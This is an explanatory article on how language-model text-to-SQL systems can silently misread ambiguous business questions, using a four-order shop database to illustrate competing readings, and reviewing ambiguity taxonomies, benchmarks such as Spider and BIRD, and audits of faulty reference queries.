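# Silent misreadings when language models turn questions into database queries

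## How a question becomes a query and a number

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Companies keep their sales, payments and customer records in databases, but most people who need figures from them cannot write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites industry statistics that about two in three workers have access to business-intelligence software and only 21% feel confident working with data. People who could not write SQL used to send their questions to an analyst and wait. Now a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write code as well as prose) can write the query, and the person who asked gets a number back in seconds or minutes.

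The number can be wrong because the query contains a mistake, or it can be the right answer to a different question. Many business questions have more than one *reading*, a meaning that a reasonable person could give the question on a particular database. A language model can settle on one reading without mentioning the others. An example with four orders introduces the database knowledge needed to see how this happens.

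### A database with four orders

A relational database holds its data in tables. Each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of fact about it. Here is the `orders` table of a very small shop, with one row per order:

| order_id | order_date | paid_date | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2026-03-05 | 2026-03-06 | completed | 60 |
| 102 | 2026-03-20 | 2026-04-02 | completed | 30 |
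| 103 | 2026-03-28 | NULL | pending | 50 |
| 104 | 2026-02-27 | 2026-03-01 | completed | 10 |

A second table, `order_items`, has one row for each product in an order:

| order_id | product |
|---|---|
| 101 | kettle |
| 101 | teapot |
| 102 | lamp |
| 103 | chair |
| 104 | mug |

The *schema* gives the names and columns of these tables and the link between them through `order_id`. It contains no data and no definition of revenue, and no column is named revenue.

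NULL marks a missing value. Order 103 has NULL under `paid_date` because the customer has not paid. NULL differs from zero and from an empty text because a comparison with NULL gives "unknown", and SQL then leaves the row out of the results. A search for orders with a payment date before 1 April finds 101 and 104, a search for payment dates from 1 April onwards finds 102, and order 103 appears in neither.

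A *filter*, written in SQL as WHERE, keeps only the rows that meet a condition. `WHERE status = 'completed'` keeps orders 101, 102 and 104. An *aggregate* computes one value from many rows. COUNT counts the rows, and SUM adds up a column. With GROUP BY, SQL computes the aggregate separately for each group, so summing `amount` by `status` gives 100 for completed orders and 50 for pending ones.

A *join* puts rows from two tables side by side wherever they share a value. Joining `orders` to `order_items` on `order_id` gives five rows:

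| order_id | amount | product |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 60 | kettle |
| 101 | 60 | teapot |
| 102 | 30 | lamp |
| 103 | 50 | chair |
| 104 | 10 | mug |

Order 101 contains two products, so its 60 now appears twice.

### "What was revenue in March?"

Someone at the shop types this question. Three different queries answer it:

```sql
-- All orders, by order date. Result: 140
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
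WHERE order_date >= '2026-03-01' AND order_date < '2026-04-01';

-- Completed orders, by order date. Result: 90
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-03-01' AND order_date < '2026-04-01'
  AND status = 'completed';

-- Completed orders, by payment date. Result: 70
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE paid_date >= '2026-03-01' AND paid_date < '2026-04-01'
  AND status = 'completed';
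```

A sales manager tracking demand may want the total of everything customers ordered in March, which is 60 + 30 + 50 = 140. A colleague who counts only completed sales leaves out the pending order and gets 90. The bookkeeper, who has to match the figure to the bank statement, wants the money that arrived in March. That excludes order 102, which the customer paid for in April, and includes order 104, which dates from February, for a total of 70. Each total is correct for its purpose, though the highest is twice the lowest.

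All three queries run without error. The database engine checks that the SQL is well formed and that the tables and columns exist. It has no access to what the person meant, so it will also run a query that no one could want. If the query for completed orders by order date includes a needless join to `order_items`, order 101 counts twice and the result is 150 instead of 90, with no warning.

Stanford's *LLMs and SQL*, a teaching page for a database course, works through a similar case with a music service. The request is for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift". One query finds users who have played a song by someone else, or no song at all, and returns four people. Another finds users who have never played a Taylor Swift song and returns one. The page attributes the difference to ambiguous English, but most people would call the longer list wrong, because it includes a user who has played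 two Taylor Swift songs. Common sense doesn't settle the March revenue case in the same way.

### What a system does with the question

Dave and colleagues give the usual formal statement of the task. The system receives a question *q* and a schema *S*, and it should output

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S),$$

which means the query *Q* with the highest probability given the question and the schema. They add that the result must match the intent of the question. Yet the intent is not among the inputs. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.45 to completed orders by order date, 0.35 to all orders by order date and 0.20 to completed orders by payment date. The formula selects the query that returns 90. The model gave more than half of its probability to other figures, and none of that shows in the output.

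In practice, a system takes several steps to turn a question into an answer. Microsoft's documentation for the data agent in Fabric, its data platform, describes a typical order: the agent processes the question and checks it against the user's permissions, finds the right data source and reads its schema, generates a query, validates the query's form, runs it, and turns the result into a readable answer.

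**Reading the schema.** With two tables, the schema fits easily into the text the model receives. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a company platform with 70,000 datasets, where the system first has to search for the relevant tables. It quotes an employee who complains that many tables look alike, and that some include logged-out users while others do not. On a platform like that, the choice of table can determine how the question is interpreted.

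The model has to match words in the question to columns in the database, a step researchers call schema linking. "March" has to be matched to a date column, and the shop has two. No column name matches "revenue", so the model has to use `amount`, the nearest candidate. The question also doesn't give a year. Dave and colleagues give the example of a film database in which "name" could mean an actor's name or a director's.

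**Writing the SQL.** The model now writes the query, and both the conditions it includes and those it omits affect what the answer measures. A person who inspects the query that returned 140 can see that it uses `order_date`, but no line shows the choice to include pending orders, because the model made it by omitting a condition.

**Running and repairing.** If the model writes `payment_date` where the column is `paid_date`, the database returns an error message, and the system can correct the name and try again. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes a plain agent of this kind with five tools, which list the tables, fetch their schemas, check a draft query, execute it, and compare the answer with the original question. OpenAI's agent also reacts to odd results, such as a query returning no rows. These repairs depend on a visible sign of error, but the figures 140, 90 and 70 all look like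 a small shop's monthly takings, and comparing them with the words "revenue in March" gives little reason to reject any of them.

The model turns the query result into a sentence, such as "Revenue in March was 90." The sentence leaves out the order date and status filter used in the query unless the designers or the model include them.

Fabric's agent also rephrases the question "for clarity and structure" before it generates the query. A rephrasing such as "total amount of completed orders placed in March" would commit the agent to one interpretation before it writes any SQL.

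### Translators and agents

The simplest text-to-SQL system makes a single pass, giving the model the question and the schema once and returning the query it writes. The system cannot look at the data, react to an error or ask the user anything. *AgentNLQ* (2026) gives the usual reasons why single calls fall short. The model lacks knowledge of the database and the company's business rules, and it often fails to check and correct its work using execution results.

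An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It can list tables, run small exploratory queries, and use the results to decide what to do next. On the shop's database, it might first request the distinct values of `status` and find "completed" and "pending", which the column name alone would not have revealed. Exploratory queries can show the options but not which one the asker has in mind, because that information isn't in the two tables. It has to come from the asker or from a definition that somebody at the company wrote down.

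Xu and colleagues built OpenAI's agent to draw on past queries, expert-written descriptions of individual tables, and company documents that define key metrics. When an instruction is unclear, the agent asks the user to clarify. If the user doesn't reply, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth, and summarises its assumptions next to the answer. An agent can look for more information, though it may not, whereas a translator has to interpret the question using only what it receives at the start.

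### From LUNAR to language models

People wanted to question databases in plain language before SQL existed. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) lists BASEBALL (1961), LUNAR (1973), RENDEZVOUS (1974) and LADDER (1977). RENDEZVOUS was by Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database. LUNAR answered questions about rock samples from the Moon. LADDER answered questions about US Navy ships and, according to *Natural Language Web Interface for Database (NLWIDB)* (2013), could query one table, or several if the joins were easy. Programmers wrote the grammar of such systems by hand, for one subject at a time.

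*Natural Language Web Interface for Database (NLWIDB)* also repeats an assumption that made the task look manageable, that a system can resolve the ambiguities of ordinary language because a database covers a limited subject. This is true of only some ambiguities. "Applicants who live in California and Arizona" must mean applicants from either state, since a person normally lives in only one. But the shop's database covers a very limited subject and still allows three answers for March.

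*Tursio Database Search* (2026) recounts that with deep learning, the field shifted to training models that translate questions into SQL, which required large sets of examples. In *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) published 10,181 questions, annotated by 11 college students, on 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Earlier collections had mostly used the same database for training and testing, but Spider tested models on databases they had not seen. The best model of the time reproduced the reference query, which the annotators had marked as correct, for only 12.4% of the questions. BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases, which hold 33.4 gigabytes of data, much closer to what companies have.

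With language models, developers could put the schema and a few examples into a prompt and get usable SQL from a general-purpose model. Others trained models specifically for SQL, and from 2025 they often used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its query returns the right result. Developers also began using agents, and benchmarks changed to suit them. Spider 2.0 has 632 problems from real company workflows, many of which require several rounds of exploration and repair. In the best published result on BIRD that Dave and colleagues found, the generated query returned the same result as the reference query 81.67% of the time.

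### Who uses these tools

The large database vendors all sell tools that turn questions into queries. Ricadela (2025), in *Businesses look to NL2SQL software to query exploding data volumes*, an article on Oracle's website, names Oracle, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon Web Services, Snowflake, Databricks and Teradata. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduced a data agent for business customers, with NTT Data and Thermo Fisher among the early users. Figures on use come mostly from the sellers. OpenAI's announcement reported that nearly all of its own product team, and more than two-thirds of its sales and marketing organisation, analyse company data with such agents.

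Snowflake, which runs data warehouses for other firms, has a product for business users called CoWork, formerly Snowflake Intelligence (CRN, *AI And Data Momentum*). On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company described the product as a natural-language interface to enterprise data. Wheatley (2026), in *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*, reported that it had 8,500 accounts in early December, more than 2,700 of them new in the last quarter. An account can represent one team or a whole firm, so the figure is a better measure of how widely the tool has spread than of how many questions people ask it.

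OpenAI advertises its agent to people who want to analyse data "without writing queries". Someone who cannot write a query usually struggles to read one too, and in the March example the choice between `order_date` and `paid_date` is visible only in the query.

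## What counts as a silent misreading

The shop's March question has several answers only if several queries count as correct, so a definition has to start from the set of correct queries. *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* (Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, 2024), a paper by two competing teams at Microsoft and the startup Waii, proposed such a definition. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous and unanswerable questions, extended it to systems that receive background knowledge, such as a glossary, along with the database.

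Let $q$ be the question, $D$ the database, $K$ the supplied knowledge, and $S$ the set of all valid, non-equivalent SQL queries on $D$. Then $f(q, D, K)$ is the set of all queries in $S$ that correctly answer $q$ given $K$.

The question is *ambiguous* if this set has two or more members and *unanswerable* if it is empty. Two queries are non-equivalent if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database, so writing the same conditions in another order adds nothing to the set. For "What was revenue in March?", with no glossary, the set contains at least the three queries that return 140, 90 and 70.

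Nobody can list the whole set for a real database, so researchers approximate it. Sullutrone and colleagues have language models write two readings for each ambiguous question, and they accept a question as unanswerable once other models fail to write a query that answers it. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated the readings in *ARCS*, another benchmark, by hand, which took one person 2.5 hours per question on average. Both approaches depend on somebody's judgement of what "correctly answers" means. Floratou and colleagues treat $f$ as if it always returned the same set, but add in a footnote that people may differ over which query fits a question.

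### Misreading, error or luck

A *silent misreading* is an answer based on a reading the asker did not intend, with no sign that a choice was made. Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks the March question and wants the money that arrived, which is 70. Only one of the possible outcomes is a silent misreading. The last row changes the question to one about profit.

| What the system does | What the bookkeeper sees | What happened |
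|---|---|---|
| Sums completed orders by order date | 90 | Silent misreading |
| Sums completed orders by payment date, without asking | 70 | Lucky guess |
| Sums by order date after a needless join to `order_items` | 150 | Plain error |
| Names a column that does not exist, then gives up | An error message | Visible failure |
| Receives "What was profit in March?" and sums completed orders | 90 | Unanswerable question answered anyway |

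The query that returns 90 belongs to the set $f$, because a colleague could have meant it. The query that returns 150 does not, because nobody means to count an order once for each product in it. Any competent reviewer can find the needless join in the second query without knowing who asked, but only a reviewer who knows what the bookkeeper wanted can tell that 90 is the wrong figure.

The shop's database stores no costs, so no query on it can give profit, even if the bookkeeper explains what they mean by profit. Floratou and colleagues give a subtler case. A table of singers has a column for cause of death and a column called `year`, which holds the year of the singer's first album. The table has no year of death, but a language model asked how many singers died of covid in 2021 is likely to filter on `year = 2021` and return a result that looks like an answer.

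The system behaves the same way in the lucky guess as in the misreading. If the sales manager, who wants 140, types the same words a minute later and gets 70, the same query is now a misreading. A correct figure is therefore weak evidence that the system understood the question.

A wrong answer is not always a silent misreading. "Revenue from completed orders placed in March was 90" gives the bookkeeper the wrong figure, but they can see what it measures and object. If the answer is only "Revenue in March was 90", they can't tell that it measures something other than what they wanted.

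### Grounded success, ungrounded success and silent failure

A benchmark needs labels that a program can assign, but a program cannot observe what the asker had in mind. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the PlanPool method, uses questions whose ambiguities annotators have listed in advance. For each conversation, it checks whether the final result matches the reference query's result and whether the system asked about every listed ambiguity.

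| | Asked about every listed ambiguity | Left at least one unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **Right result** | Grounded success | Ungrounded success |
| **Wrong result** | (no name) | Silent failure |

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the March question again, and the annotators have listed which orders count and which date applies as its two ambiguities. An agent asks about the orders but chooses the date without asking. If it filters on `order_date`, it returns 90, a silent failure. If it filters on `paid_date`, it returns 70, an ungrounded success. Li and colleagues count the ungrounded success as a weakness too, because the same behaviour would have failed if the user had meant something slightly different.

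Silent failure is a wider category than silent misreading. For example, the agent might ask about the orders, choose the right date by luck, and then join `order_items`. It returns 130 because it counts order 101 twice. The join caused the error, but the result is still labeled a silent failure because the agent never asked about the date. Li and colleagues limit this problem by keeping only tasks that their agent solved when it had all the clarifications in advance. Some of the problem remains. On one of their test sets, an agent without PlanPool still gave a wrong result in 8.7% of tasks after asking about every listed ambiguity.

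The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. If an agent gives a wrong figure and writes "I used the order date" under it, the result is labeled a silent failure because the agent asked no question, even though the bookkeeper can see the choice. An ambiguity that the annotators overlooked doesn't affect the label, so an agent that misreads the question only on that point is counted in the unnamed cell.

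### Kinds of ambiguity

Early work dealt mostly with names. *Spider*'s questions tend to repeat the column names, and *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) made them ambiguous by replacing one column with two near-synonyms, and did something similar with tables and joins. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, objected that duplicated tables and columns make for unrealistic databases, and built new ones in which the ambiguity comes from the grammar of the question as well. Sullutrone and colleagues distinguish seven kinds:

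| Kind | Question | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "What activities does each gym offer?" | A list for every gym, or only the activities that all gyms share |
| Attachment | "List the professors and students in engineering" | Engineering professors and students, or all professors and the engineering students |
| Overlapping column names | "Show the students' emails" | `personal_email` or `institutional_email` |
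| Entities | "What did Smith order?" | Either of two customers called Smith |
| Vague words | "List recent courses" | Courses since any cut-off date one might choose |
| Missing user facts | "What are my courses?" | One reading for each person who might be asking |
| Conflicting definitions | "Which students perform best?" | Either of two stored definitions of performance |

The vague words differ from the rest because no list of their readings is complete. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that linguists often treat vagueness and ambiguity as separate, but group them for simplicity. Hu and colleagues also group them, but have the user pick from a list for the ambiguous "New York" and set a number for the vague "high transaction amount".

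Most business questions combine several kinds of ambiguity. In the March question, "in March" fits two date columns, and "revenue" can include or exclude pending orders. For this reason, Hu and colleagues classify each ambiguity twice, once by whether it lies in the meaning of the words or the structure of the sentence, and once by whether it leads to a choice of column, table, value or computation. In their own revenue example, the total depends on how the query treats refunded, cancelled and partly returned orders.

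The line between ambiguous and unanswerable questions is less clear than the formulas suggest. Sullutrone and colleagues class a request for grades "in alphabetic notation" as unanswerable if the system has no rule for turning numbers into letters. They class "What are my courses?" as ambiguous, even though the system doesn't know who is asking, because each possible user gives one valid query. One could equally say that each possible grading rule gives one valid query. The practical difference is that users know who they are but may not know the official grading scale. The March question resembles the one about grades if the shop has an official definition of revenue that the system never received. It is still more useful to treat it as ambiguous, because the bookkeeper can say which figure they want.

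*AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that resolves ambiguities through multiple-choice questions, and classifies them by where the missing information should come from. *Database-sourced* ambiguity concerns the choice of tables, columns, stored values and operations. "Oldest user" could refer to age or registration date, and "Show me users by registration date" could mean sorting, grouping or filtering. *LLM-sourced* ambiguity concerns what the language model must know or infer beyond the database. "Players taller than Michael Jordan" doesn't specify whether Jordan's height should come from the database or elsewhere, and "after the 2018 World Cup" could mean after the final match or after that year.

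The AmbiSQL categories and the seven kinds overlap most on column names. Ding and colleagues have no category for scope, attachment or conflicting definitions. Sullutrone and colleagues have no category for the choice between a fact stored in the database and one from the model's own knowledge, which can change the answer even when every word of the question is clear.

Ding and colleagues also include cases that have only one reading. If someone asks about New York City and the column stores "NYC", the meaning is clear, but the system has to find the matching value. A query that searches for "New York City" and finds nothing is simply an error. Their list is wide because they look for phrases that cause a system to write a query other than the one the user intended. By that test, a phrase can stop being ambiguous when a better model comes out, whereas under the set-based definition the March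 question has three readings whichever model writes the SQL.

### Three hard cases

**A glossary defines the word.** Suppose the shop adds a glossary to $K$ that defines revenue as the total of completed orders by payment date. The set $f$ shrinks to the query that returns 70, so the question is no longer ambiguous, and a system that returns 90 has made a plain error. Systems can easily make this error. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on text-to-SQL tasks systematically ignored the knowledge supplied with BIRD questions and relied on what they had learned before.

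The sales manager is a harder case. They have never opened the glossary, and by "revenue" they mean everything customers ordered, so they get 70 when they wanted 140. By the formal definition, the system answered an unambiguous question correctly, but it used a reading the manager did not intend. A glossary settles what the company means by a word, but it settles what the asker means only if the asker knows the definition or sees it next to the figure. A partial glossary helps less. If it limits revenue to completed orders but doesn't mention dates, 90 and 70 are both still possible answers.

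Ding and colleagues take the phrase **"Fresno schools"** from a BIRD question about the average number of test takers at schools that opened in 1980. Fresno is both a Californian city and the county around it, and the database has a `City` column and a `County` column. The phrase therefore has two possible readings, and local usage might favour the city without ruling out the county.

If the `County` column is removed, Hu and colleagues treat such a case as resolved. In their example, "New York" can mean a city or a state, but it is unambiguous if the database has only a city column. This sensibly spares the user a pointless question, but someone who meant the county receives the figure for the city, even though the database can no longer answer their question. The formal definition misses this because whether a query counts as correct depends only on the words, regardless of who typed them.

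The query that returned 70 includes only completed orders and dates them by payment. The bookkeeper, who has to match a bank statement, wants all the money that arrived, whatever the status of the order. Without the status filter, the query still returns 70 for now, because the only pending order is also the only unpaid one. The two results will differ once a customer pays in advance.

Floratou and colleagues would count two readings here because the readings would return different results for some possible contents of the database. Saparina and Lapata would count one, because they call two queries non-equivalent only if they produce different results on the given database, whose values they take as known. Sullutrone and colleagues define the term as Floratou and colleagues do, but their benchmark excludes questions whose two readings return the same result.

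The better definition depends on how the query is used. If the bookkeeper copies 70 into this month's report, the choice of reading made no difference. If the shop saves the query and runs it every month, this month's correct figure has led the bookkeeper to accept a reading that will give wrong figures later.

### Is almost every question ambiguous?

Taken literally, the formal definition invites an objection that would make it useless. It runs as follows:

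1. A question is ambiguous if two non-equivalent queries both answer it correctly.
2. Two queries are non-equivalent if any possible contents of the database would separate them, however unlikely.
3. The words of almost any question leave some small matter open, such as ties, duplicate rows, missing values or rounding, and each way of settling it gives a different query.
4. Nothing in the words makes one of these queries incorrect.
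5. So almost every question is ambiguous.
6. A label that fits almost every question cannot help a system decide when to ask, or a user decide when to worry.

Even a question that seems clear, such as "Which was the largest order in March?", can become two different queries. One sorts March's orders by amount and returns the first, and the other returns every order whose amount equals the maximum. Both return order 101 today, but if there were a second order of 60, the first query would return one order and the second would return both.

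Researchers disagree about such cases. *SpotIt* (2025), which uses formal verification to check how benchmarks grade answers, marks a question as ambiguous because neither the question nor its supporting notes give a rule for ties. Duplicate rows cause similar trouble. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025), graders that ignore duplicates accept some wrong queries, and graders that count them reject some correct ones. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, used a language model to classify the questions in 15 datasets, checked its labels against experts', and found that only a small fraction of the questions were unambiguous. Their standard was strict, however, because a question also had to make clear which data to use, and someone querying a known database need not specify that.

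The best evidence on how people judge ambiguity comes from Floratou and colleagues. Two annotators labeled 272 questions from KaggleDBQA, a benchmark built on real databases, and the team counted a question as ambiguous if either annotator marked it. Even under this generous rule, 112 questions, about 41%, counted as ambiguous. The annotators gave the same label to about 62% of the questions, so only about nine were marked ambiguous by both. Two people marking questions at random at the same rates would have agreed about as often. The annotators were applying the formal definition, but they evidently could not tell from it which queries to count as correct.

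One reply rejects the fourth premise and counts only readings a user could mean. Gomm and colleagues support this reply with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers say as much as is needed and leave a reasonable listener to fill in the rest. Near-universal conventions fill some gaps, as when "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. Speakers leave other gaps on purpose, as when someone who asks for the "relationship between" two columns may accept any standard measure of correlation. A gap becomes a problem when no convention fills it and the speaker didn't leave it on purpose, as in "What is the average temperature?" with no place given.

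Benchmark builders apply this reply in different ways. Hu and colleagues write down their conventions for ties and rounding and give them to the model, as a product might store a user's preferences. They do not count a departure from these conventions as a reading. *FALCON* (2026), a framework for generating training examples, rejects alternative queries that differ "only in implementation style". Sullutrone and colleagues had two experts check a sample of their questions, and the experts found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous ones.

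This makes the label useful again, but someone now has to decide what a user could mean. Floratou and colleagues suggest a definition that takes account of how likely each reading is, but leave the details to later work. Any such definition needs a cut-off. Suppose half the people at the shop who ask about revenue mean all orders, three in ten mean completed orders, and two in ten, including the bookkeeper, mean payments. A rule that ignores readings below 25% would drop payments, and the bookkeeper would get the wrong figure every month. A lower cut-off would protect the bookkeeper but mean more interruptions for everyone else. Nobody can set the cut-off well without knowing how much harm a wrong figure does.

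Another reply rejects the second premise and counts only readings that change the answer on the current data. This is Saparina and Lapata's definition, and under it no reading of the largest-order question counts as a misreading until a tie occurs. The definition is practical because a system can run two candidate queries and compare the results without judging what anyone meant. However, it misses a saved query that goes wrong in a later month. It also does not help when a tie does occur, because the two queries then return different rows and the asker may not care which they get.

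The two replies work better together. A reading that nobody would mean doesn't count even if it changes the number, and a reading that changes nothing can be left for later unless someone saves the query. The definition already excludes the first kind by requiring a reading to be "reasonable". People can disagree about what is reasonable in borderline cases, as the two annotators did, but the readings behind the three figures for March are all clearly reasonable.

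Even if all six premises are true, it doesn't follow that most answers are silent misreadings. An ambiguous question is misread only if the asker meant something else. If the person who asked for the largest order had no view on ties, the system cannot have misread them on that point. But people often have no settled view on points that do matter. Gomm and colleagues cite Nicholas Belkin's old hypothesis from information science that people cannot specify exactly what they need because the need arises from gaps in their knowledge. The sales manager may never have thought about pending orders before asking. The intended reading can then only be the one they would choose on seeing 140 and 90 side by side, and showing them only one figure does not reveal which that is.

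## What a match with the reference answer proves

Benchmark builders cannot show every asker both 140 and 90, so they settle the intended reading in advance. An annotator writes a question and one query that answers it, called the reference query. A system earns a point when its query agrees with the reference query.

The usual test of agreement is *execution accuracy*. A grading program runs both queries on the benchmark's database and compares the results. *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which $\hat{y}$ is the generated query, $y^*$ the reference query and $D$ the database:

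$$\mathrm{EX}(\hat{y}, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(\hat{y}, D) = \mathrm{Exec}(y^*, D) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A system's score is the average over all $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{EX}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{EX}(\hat{y}_i, y^*_i).$$

According to *SpotIt*, BIRD's grader treats a result as a set of rows, so two results match if they contain the same rows, regardless of order or repetition. If a question asks which orders the shop received in March, a query with the needless join to `order_items` lists order 101 twice and still passes, although the same join changed the total from 90 to 150 when the question asked for a sum. Some papers add a score called Soft-F1, which gives partial credit when two results share some rows. It makes no difference to the revenue question, whose answer is a single figure.

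### How a wrong query passes and a right one fails

Suppose the reference query for March revenue sums completed orders by order date and returns 90. Suppose also that order 103, a March order that isn't completed, has no amount entered yet, so its amount is NULL. SUM skips NULLs, so a query that adds up all of March's orders also returns 60 + 30 = 90 and is marked correct. Once someone enters the missing 50, the reference query still returns 90, but the other query returns 140.

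In real benchmarks, a query that misreads the question can still match the reference answer. Zhu and Choi describe a question whose reference query averages a customer's order totals. A model averaged the prices of individual items instead and got the same figure, because each of that customer's orders in the database held a single item.

Sometimes matching results hide an ambiguity in the question. One BIRD question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. One query counts patients, while another counts examinations, so a patient examined twice is counted twice. Both return 2 on BIRD's database, so either is marked correct and the score doesn't show that the question has two readings. *SpotIt* classes the question as ambiguous, since a hospital might want to know its workload or the number of people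 it saw.

A correct query can also be marked wrong. One Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference query passes the two coordinates in the wrong order and returns weather data from Ukraine. A system that gets the order right returns different data and scores zero.

This can happen even when the reference query has no mistake. If the annotator meant completed orders by order date, the bookkeeper's answer of 70 also scores zero, though nothing in the question rules it out.

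### An audit of the reference queries

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, checked how often the benchmarks themselves are at fault. They went through the 498 distinct questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. They also checked the 121 questions of Spider 2.0-Snow (the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on Snowflake) whose reference queries are public. They read each question against the schema, ran the reference query and parts of it, and looked up specialist terms. They sorted the faults into four patterns, and a question can show more than one:

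| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | The question sets a strict limit, but the query includes the limit itself | 77 | 39 |
| The annotator misunderstood the data or schema | A query about schools also counts school districts | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator lacked specialist knowledge | A query about Formula 1 leaves out drivers who finished a lap behind | 28 | 9 |
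| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" fits a column in two different tables | 78 | 20 |
| **Questions with at least one fault** | | **263 (52.8%)** | **80 (66.1%)** |

Ambiguity affects 29.7% of the faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and 25% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow, or about one in six of all the questions checked in each benchmark.

The Spider figure overstates the number of competing readings. In seven of the 20 cases, the reference query strips quotation marks from the text it returns, though the question never asks for this. A system that keeps the quotation marks is marked wrong, but no user would understand its answer differently. On BIRD the count may well be too low, because an auditor has little reason to look for another reading when the annotator's seems natural. Floratou and colleagues' generous count, on a different benchmark, was far higher at 41%.

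Jin and colleagues then tested whether the faults affect the scores. They drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, found faults in 48, and corrected the questions, the background notes and the reference queries. When a wrong query still returned the same result as the reference query by coincidence, they added rows to the database to make the results differ. They ran five leading open-source systems on the original and the corrected versions. CHESS, which splits the work among several specialised agents, rose from 62% to 81% and from fourth place to first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 71% to 69% and from first place to third.

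The corrections moved CHESS from wrong to right on 26 questions. On 12 of them, only the reference query changed, and 11 of CHESS's original queries already matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had marked correct answers wrong. On the other 14, the researchers also rewrote the question or the notes, so CHESS was answering a clearer question. A typical rewrite took a question about the slowest third lap in "the French Grand Prix" and specified that the race could be from any year and that the answer should be the driver's ID. Real users' questions aren't edited this way, so the 81% is weak evidence of how CHESS would handle questions as people ask them.

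OpenSearch-SQL lost points partly because it had made the same mistakes as the annotators. On four questions, both had counted repeated rows separately when they should have counted them once.

A longer study by the same team, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), re-scored 16 systems. CHESS moved from seventh place to a tie for first, and the systems shifted by five places on average. To check whether the small sample caused these shifts, the team compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (0.85), but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32, which with 16 systems could easily be chance). The corrections therefore probably caused most of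 the reshuffling, rather than the choice of questions.

The team used a language model to help review the questions, and revised each one for up to three rounds until they and the reviewer agreed. The corrected references may therefore lean towards the queries that language models tend to write, which would favour the systems under test, and 12 of the 16 systems did gain.

### Reading the current leaderboards

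Execution accuracy decides the rankings on both benchmarks. On BIRD's hidden test set, the best system of 2026 matched 81.95% of the reference queries. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* reports 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. Google Cloud reports 76.13% on BIRD's track for single trained models, which doesn't allow elaborate retrieval or agents. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a system called Native mini led XLANG Lab's leaderboard at the end of May 2026 with 90.31%, ahead of AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.28% and ByteDance with 84.10%.

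A score of 90% is hard to reconcile with an audit that found faults in two thirds of the questions it checked. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark has changed. Its maintainers rewrote ambiguous questions in July 2025, after the first audit, but Jin and Zhu still found faults in 62.8% of the same 121 questions in a copy from that August. The maintainers updated the reference queries again in October 2025. Some faults also don't affect the result on the available data, and developers who submit repeatedly can learn a benchmark's conventions, such as how it handles quotation marks. Without a new audit, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributes to the discrepancy.

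Correcting a benchmark can change a model's score by several points. When BIRD released a cleaner development set in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, with no change to either model.

### Running both queries on many databases

Two different queries can return the same result on one database by luck, so one remedy is to compare them on several databases. Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed this for text-to-SQL in 2020, under the name "distilled test suites". In the shop's case, one database might give order 103 an amount, which would make the query for all orders fail. Another might include a pending order that the customer has already paid for. On that database, the two payment-date queries, with and without the status filter, would return different results, although both return 70 today.

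If two queries return different results on any of the databases, that proves the queries differ. If their results match on all of them, the queries are more likely to mean the same thing, but another database might still produce different results. The main advantage of this method over formal checking is that it can handle any SQL the database engine can run.

*SynSQL* (2026) generates the extra databases automatically and requires a query to match the reference on both the original and the generated ones. This lowered scores on BIRD by 6–9%. Rankings there stayed mostly the same, but on the older Spider benchmark the Graphix system overtook C3. *ParSEval*, by Chen, Miao and colleagues, offers a similar tool for developers. It shows the database on which a generated query and the reference give different results, and lets the developer choose whether repeated rows count.

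### Searching for a database that separates two queries

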